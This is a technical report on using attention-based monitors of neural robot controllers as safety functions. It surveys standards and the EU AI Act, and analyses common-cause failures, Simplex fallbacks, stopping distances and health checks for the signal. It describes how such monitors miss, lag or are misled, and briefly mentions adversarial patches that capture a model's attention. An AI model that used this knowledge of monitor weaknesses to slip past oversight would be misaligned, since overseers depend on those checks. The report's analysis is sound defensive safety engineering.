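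BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the new part 1, covers class II only in combination with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its first part as requirements for AI in safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. An engineer who wants to certify an attention monitor therefore does not yet have a complete set of standards to follow.

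TR 5469 does address internal model signals. It describes monitors that use neuron activations, and it lists what their developers should consider:

- which faults the monitor detects
- how those faults show up while the system runs
- how well different monitors perform
- what action follows an alarm

TR 5469 also has a section on attention, which recommends attention maps for finding errors in a model but says explanations of such models are always incomplete. A separate passage on explainable AI says an explanation taken from a network's middle layers can't justify safe behaviour on its own, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. The experiments on backup heads and opposing layers support this warning. But TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, so no system can pass an audit against it.

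For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. An attention monitor can cause both kinds. It malfunctions if its code sums attention over the wrong image patches. It can also correctly measure high attention on a bowl while the gripper closes beside it, in which case the hazard comes from a limitation of the design.

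ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) builds on the ISO 26262 series. It has chapters on assurance arguments, safety requirements, validation and operation, with sections on choosing thresholds and reapproving a system after retraining. No heading in these chapters mentions internal model signals.

In aviation, the required evidence depends on how much people rely on a system. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA's overview covers explainability and monitoring during operation but doesn't mention attention or other internal signals.

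EASA is also still developing its rules. It published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. In June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Detailed specifications on trustworthy AI have been at the proposal stage since November 2025, and EASA intends them to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

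### An evidence ladder

The steps in the table below are this report's synthesis and are not part of any standard. Each step requires its own evidence and the evidence for every step above it.

| What the signal can do | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Help engineers examine a run afterwards | The software computes it correctly, and intervention tests support any claim about causes |
| 2. Warn an operator | It predicts failures in new runs better than cheaper signals, and operators decide better with it |
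| 3. Stop the robot, where other safeguards are sufficient without it | Tests on the physical robot show an acceptable false-stop rate and safe stops |
| 4. Stop the robot, where safety depends on it | Tests limit missed and late stops for each hazard, include adaptive attacks and are repeated after every model change |
| 5. Change a movement or remove a protection | Tests with the signal in control limit the rate of wrong decisions, including in misleading scenes |

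The same stop can be on step 3 or step 4, depending on what else protects people. TR 5469 makes a similar distinction, with a separate usage level for AI that clearly adds protection but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

OGAM is designed to stop a robot, so it needs at least the evidence for step 3. Its current evidence covers only part of step 2, because nobody has tested whether it helps operators. Its tests were all in simulation, so they include no measurements of a physical arm coming to rest.

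The navigation monitor by Jeong and colleagues also belongs on step 3, because it controls when the robot turns back but not how it avoids obstacles. Mainly, it still lacks evidence that robots that turn back complete more of their routes.

KNOWS is on step 5 because it removes collision protection from whichever object attention selects. Park and colleagues tested it with the signal in control, which neither of the other two evaluations did on a comparable scale. They don't report wrong exemptions, though their 2,400 simulated runs with the filter would have been enough to measure them. If the runs were independent and none contained a wrong exemption, the rate would be below about 0.13% for those tasks.

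Designers can also reduce the evidence they need by limiting what the signal can do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, for example, attention sets only how many planned movements a robot executes at once. If tests show that the robot is safe at every permitted number, even when the number changes during a run, a wrong attention reading can make the robot slower or less accurate but not unsafe.

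## What should happen when the signal fails?

A robot with an attention monitor can avoid an accident if the controller gets the movement right or the monitor catches the mistake. How much the monitor adds to safety depends on whether it fails independently of the controller. The monitor reads attention from the controller's own network, so both depend on the same camera images. A smear on the lens can send the arm toward the wrong object and also distort the attention that should reveal the error.

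This is a common-cause failure. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 runs. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. If p is the failure rate and β the shared fraction, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

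The two now fail together about once in 925 runs, almost 11 times as often as before. Making the monitor's own faults ten times rarer would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the joint failures.

The detection rates of OGAM, the monitor by Darwish and colleagues, reflect any causes of failure shared by the controller and the monitor that arose in testing, because they come from runs in which the controller had failed. But the tests ran in a simulator, which has no dirty lenses, loose cables or overheated computers. To learn what such faults do, engineers have to cause them deliberately, for example by covering the lens or freezing the image, and record whether the controller and the monitor fail together.

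The monitor is useful because it reads the controller's network, so some dependence on that network is unavoidable. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a robot model's internal activations. On a real robot, it separated successes from failures better than the methods it was compared with. It did worse on harder tasks, such as one with coffee beans, where a failure can happen by chance during normal movements and show up in only a small part of the image. The paper suggests that the activations may barely change in such cases, and that internal signals and visual signs of progress complement each other. However, a dirty lens would still affect a second signal from the same camera, but not one from a force sensor in the gripper.

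### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simpler one that they can. A switching rule determines which one controls the system. Runtime assurance is the broader term for designs that supervise an untrusted component while it runs.

A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over from it and keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge only while every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable, because switching after the system enters an unrecoverable state would be too late.

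A robot's speed and its distance from an obstacle determine whether it can still stop, and an attention share of 0.2 on the bowl measures neither. Because attention doesn't measure recoverability, it is better used as an additional trigger, so that the system switches if the distance gets too short or the attention alarm goes off. If the alarm misses a failure, the distance rule can still trigger the switch. Requiring both conditions would let a missed alarm prevent the switch even when the distance was too short.

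### How early must the switch come?

If a robot moves at speed v until it starts braking, the distance it covers between going wrong and standing still is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{detect}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t_{\text{sense}}$ is the wait for the next measurement, $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the monitor reacts, and a is the deceleration.

The navigation robot built by Jeong and colleagues has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it can stop within 12.5 centimetres. But its model takes about four seconds per step. If the robot goes wrong just after taking an image, about four seconds pass before the next one, and the nine steps that the alarm requires take another 36. In this worst case, a robot at top speed would travel 0.5 × 40 + 0.125 ≈ 20 metres before stopping. In simulated runs that had gone off course, the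 robot was typically 2.4 to 3.0 metres from its route.

The robot's obstacle avoidance uses a laser scanner (LiDAR) and updates ten times a second. If it needs one update to sense an obstacle and another to react, the total stopping distance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 ≈ 0.23 metres. The laser scanner can stop the robot in time for a person standing two metres ahead, but the attention alarm can't.

Robot arms have the same problem over shorter distances. OGAM gets a new attention map from π0.5 once a second and waits for three seconds of deviation, so it can take up to four seconds to respond. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second could travel 40 centimetres in that time, and many objects on a table are closer than that. A shorter wait would cause more false stops.

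One solution is to slow the hand to 2 centimetres per second as soon as the score crosses its threshold, and decide what to do after the three-second wait. The hand then moves 6 centimetres during the wait instead of 30, and speeds up again if the score recovers. OGAM's comparison tolerates differences in speed, but tests would have to show that the robot model does too.

### Where is it safe to stop?

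For a robot arm over a table, stopping is usually safe, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is exposed to the traffic behind. Braking from 30 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and the car has to steer throughout. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback must be able to fly it until it lands. When a system can't safely stop at once, an alarm is of little use without a second controller that can sense its surroundings and steer independently of the first.

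OGAM's fallback is to stop the arm, which depends on neither the camera nor the model once the stop has begun. But stopping doesn't undo what the arm has already done. If it has turned on a stove, as happened in one of OpenVLA's runs, the kitchen also needs a way to switch the stove off.

When attention is ambiguous, KNOWS, the collision filter by Park and colleagues, treats every object the segmentation network has found in the camera images as an obstacle. This fallback does not protect objects that the network has missed, such as an undetected glass.

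The cautious mode would also pull the hand off a bowl it was grasping whenever attention became ambiguous. Once the hand surrounds the bowl, the safety margin h between them is negative. If h is −2 centimetres and γ is 0.25, the filter's rule as written requires h to be at least −1.5 centimetres after the next step, so the hand has to back away. A fallback therefore needs a separate rule for objects the hand already holds.

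KNOWS also has an emergency stop that sets the hand's movement and rotation to zero when no movement is safe. The filter doesn't change gripper commands, so the model could apparently still open the gripper and drop what the hand is holding. Stopping also doesn't help when the obstacle is moving toward the hand.

Jeong and colleagues' robot drives back to its last good position under a separate controller. Of the three fallbacks, this one has the most independent sensor, since the laser scanner still works if the camera is dirty. But the robot also uses the model's camera to estimate its position on the way back, although the laser scanner and a motion sensor contribute to that estimate and may compensate for a bad image. All the programs also run on one onboard computer, so a crash could stop the model, the monitor and the fallback together.

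The return controller is a neural network with 4.9 million parameters that learned by trial and error. It is far smaller than the navigation model, which has 8 billion, but it has no proof of safety, so it isn't a trusted controller in the Simplex sense. In simulation, it collided in 5.1% of 5-metre trips and 14.5% of 20-metre trips. A late alarm therefore makes the return more dangerous, because it lets the robot stray further. If the alarm is very late, the saved position may itself be off the route.

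The controller keeps only laser points between 10 centimetres and 1 metre above the floor. A staircase going down produces no points in that band, so it would look like open floor. For a robot near stairs, stopping and calling for help would be safer than driving back. This would also be safer after a second alarm at the same place, since the navigation model can repeat its mistake after the robot drives back.

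### Missing, late, frozen, ambiguous or wrong

The attention signal can also fail while the robot is working perfectly. A health check tests whether a reading is fit to use, without evaluating the robot's behavior.

| Failure of the signal | Example | Can a health check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | After a software update, the monitor looks for a layer that no longer exists | Yes, with a deadline for every reading |
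| Late | The computer is overloaded and readings arrive after the movement | Yes, by comparing the image's time stamp with a clock |
| Frozen | The camera keeps sending the same image | Usually, if the joint sensors show that the arm is moving |
| Ambiguous | A bowl and a glass have nearly the same score | Yes, by requiring a minimum gap |
| Confidently wrong | The glass has a clear lead although the bowl is the target | No |

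A monitor that sends only alarms is silent when nothing is wrong and also when its program has crashed. It should instead send a regular confirmation, and a timer should start the fallback if the confirmation doesn't arrive. The timer needs its own hardware, or the crash that silences the monitor could stop the timer as well.

The right response to a missing reading depends on how the system uses the signal. Without a current reading, KNOWS has no basis for exempting any object, so it should stop doing so. A robot with OGAM could continue if its other safeguards are sufficient without the monitor. Otherwise, it has to switch to its fallback.

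Engineers also need to set a maximum age for readings. In KNOWS, the newest attention reading stays the same for all eight movements of a plan in normal operation, so a check that flags any repeated value would constantly raise false alarms. By the last movement, the image behind the reading is about 0.6 seconds old, including the time the model needs to produce the plan. The filter adds further delay by averaging over several frames.

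Such delays may not show up in recorded runs. Darwish and colleagues filled the gaps between OGAM's readings by interpolation, which requires the next reading. With π0.5, a live monitor would have to wait up to a second for it. Removing interpolation didn't change the detection rates, so the monitor could also work without it.

When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, KNOWS keeps the object at its last known position. This works for a stationary bowl, but if an object moves at 10 centimetres per second and stays hidden for 1.5 seconds, the filter protects a spot 15 centimetres away from it. Jeong and colleagues' controller instead gradually reduces the weight of obstacles that its scanner no longer detects. After ten updates, or about a second, an obstacle has 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of its original weight on the robot's map, and as the weight fades, the robot can drive into an obstacle that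 is still there. A health check could limit how long either system may rely on the stored position of an object it can't detect.

A start-up test can catch other errors. The monitor processes a stored image for which engineers know the correct reading, and the robot stays off if the result differs. The test would reveal a changed model or a wrong head number, but it can't detect a camera that has moved.

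No health check catches a signal that is confidently wrong, because the reading itself looks normal. Catching these errors requires a different source of information. Most of the failures OGAM misses are near-misses, where a sensor for the gripper's opening could often help, since a gripper that closes completely is holding nothing. In KNOWS, the filter could exempt an object only if a separate recognition program, given the instruction, picks the same object. The program and the robot model would still use the same camera, but the program would be less likely to repeat a mistake the robot model has learned.

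### Redundancy inside one transformer

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose building redundancy into the model itself. They start from the car safety standard ISO 26262, which lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two subsystems that each meet a lower level, provided they are independent. In their design, separate encoders process the camera images and the laser data and pass the results to a shared representation. If one sensor fails, the other should still supply enough information for the car to keep operating.

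Having different sensors is an advantage, since fog or glare may affect one more than the other, but their data is independent only in the early stages of processing. The proposed implementation projects the laser points onto the camera's image plane, turns them into a depth map, aligns that map with the camera image and feeds the combined data to a single transformer. A camera that has shifted on its mount would therefore misplace the laser data too, and a fault in the shared transformer would affect everything after it.

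Kirchner and colleagues compare the way attention combines sensors to the voting in traditional safety systems. The comparison is weak because a voter limits the influence of a faulty sensor, and attention does not necessarily do so. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle as 10, 10 and 2 metres, and the third is faulty. A voter that takes the middle value gets 10 metres. If attention gives the faulty sensor a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the combined value is 3.6 metres. Adversarial patches show that a small disturbance can attract most of a model's attention.

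Kirchner and colleagues present their proposal as a concept, without experiments, and leave verifying the independence to future work. For now, the proposal offers a way to keep a car's main model working when a sensor degrades. The car would still need a fallback outside that model, such as emergency braking with its own sensor and computer.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a separate fallback or set a test for whether a backup is independent. It also requires protection against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail.

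These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. They will apply to AI in the regulated products of Annex I from 2 August 2028.

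Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to a robot arm sold as machinery. The regulation exempted machinery from most of the Act, as cars and aircraft already were. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, it must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components.

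The amended Act counts a component as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A collision filter like KNOWS fits this definition. A monitor sold only to save time by ending hopeless runs early probably doesn't, unless someone relies on it to prevent harm.

Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards that would make these duties concrete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development.
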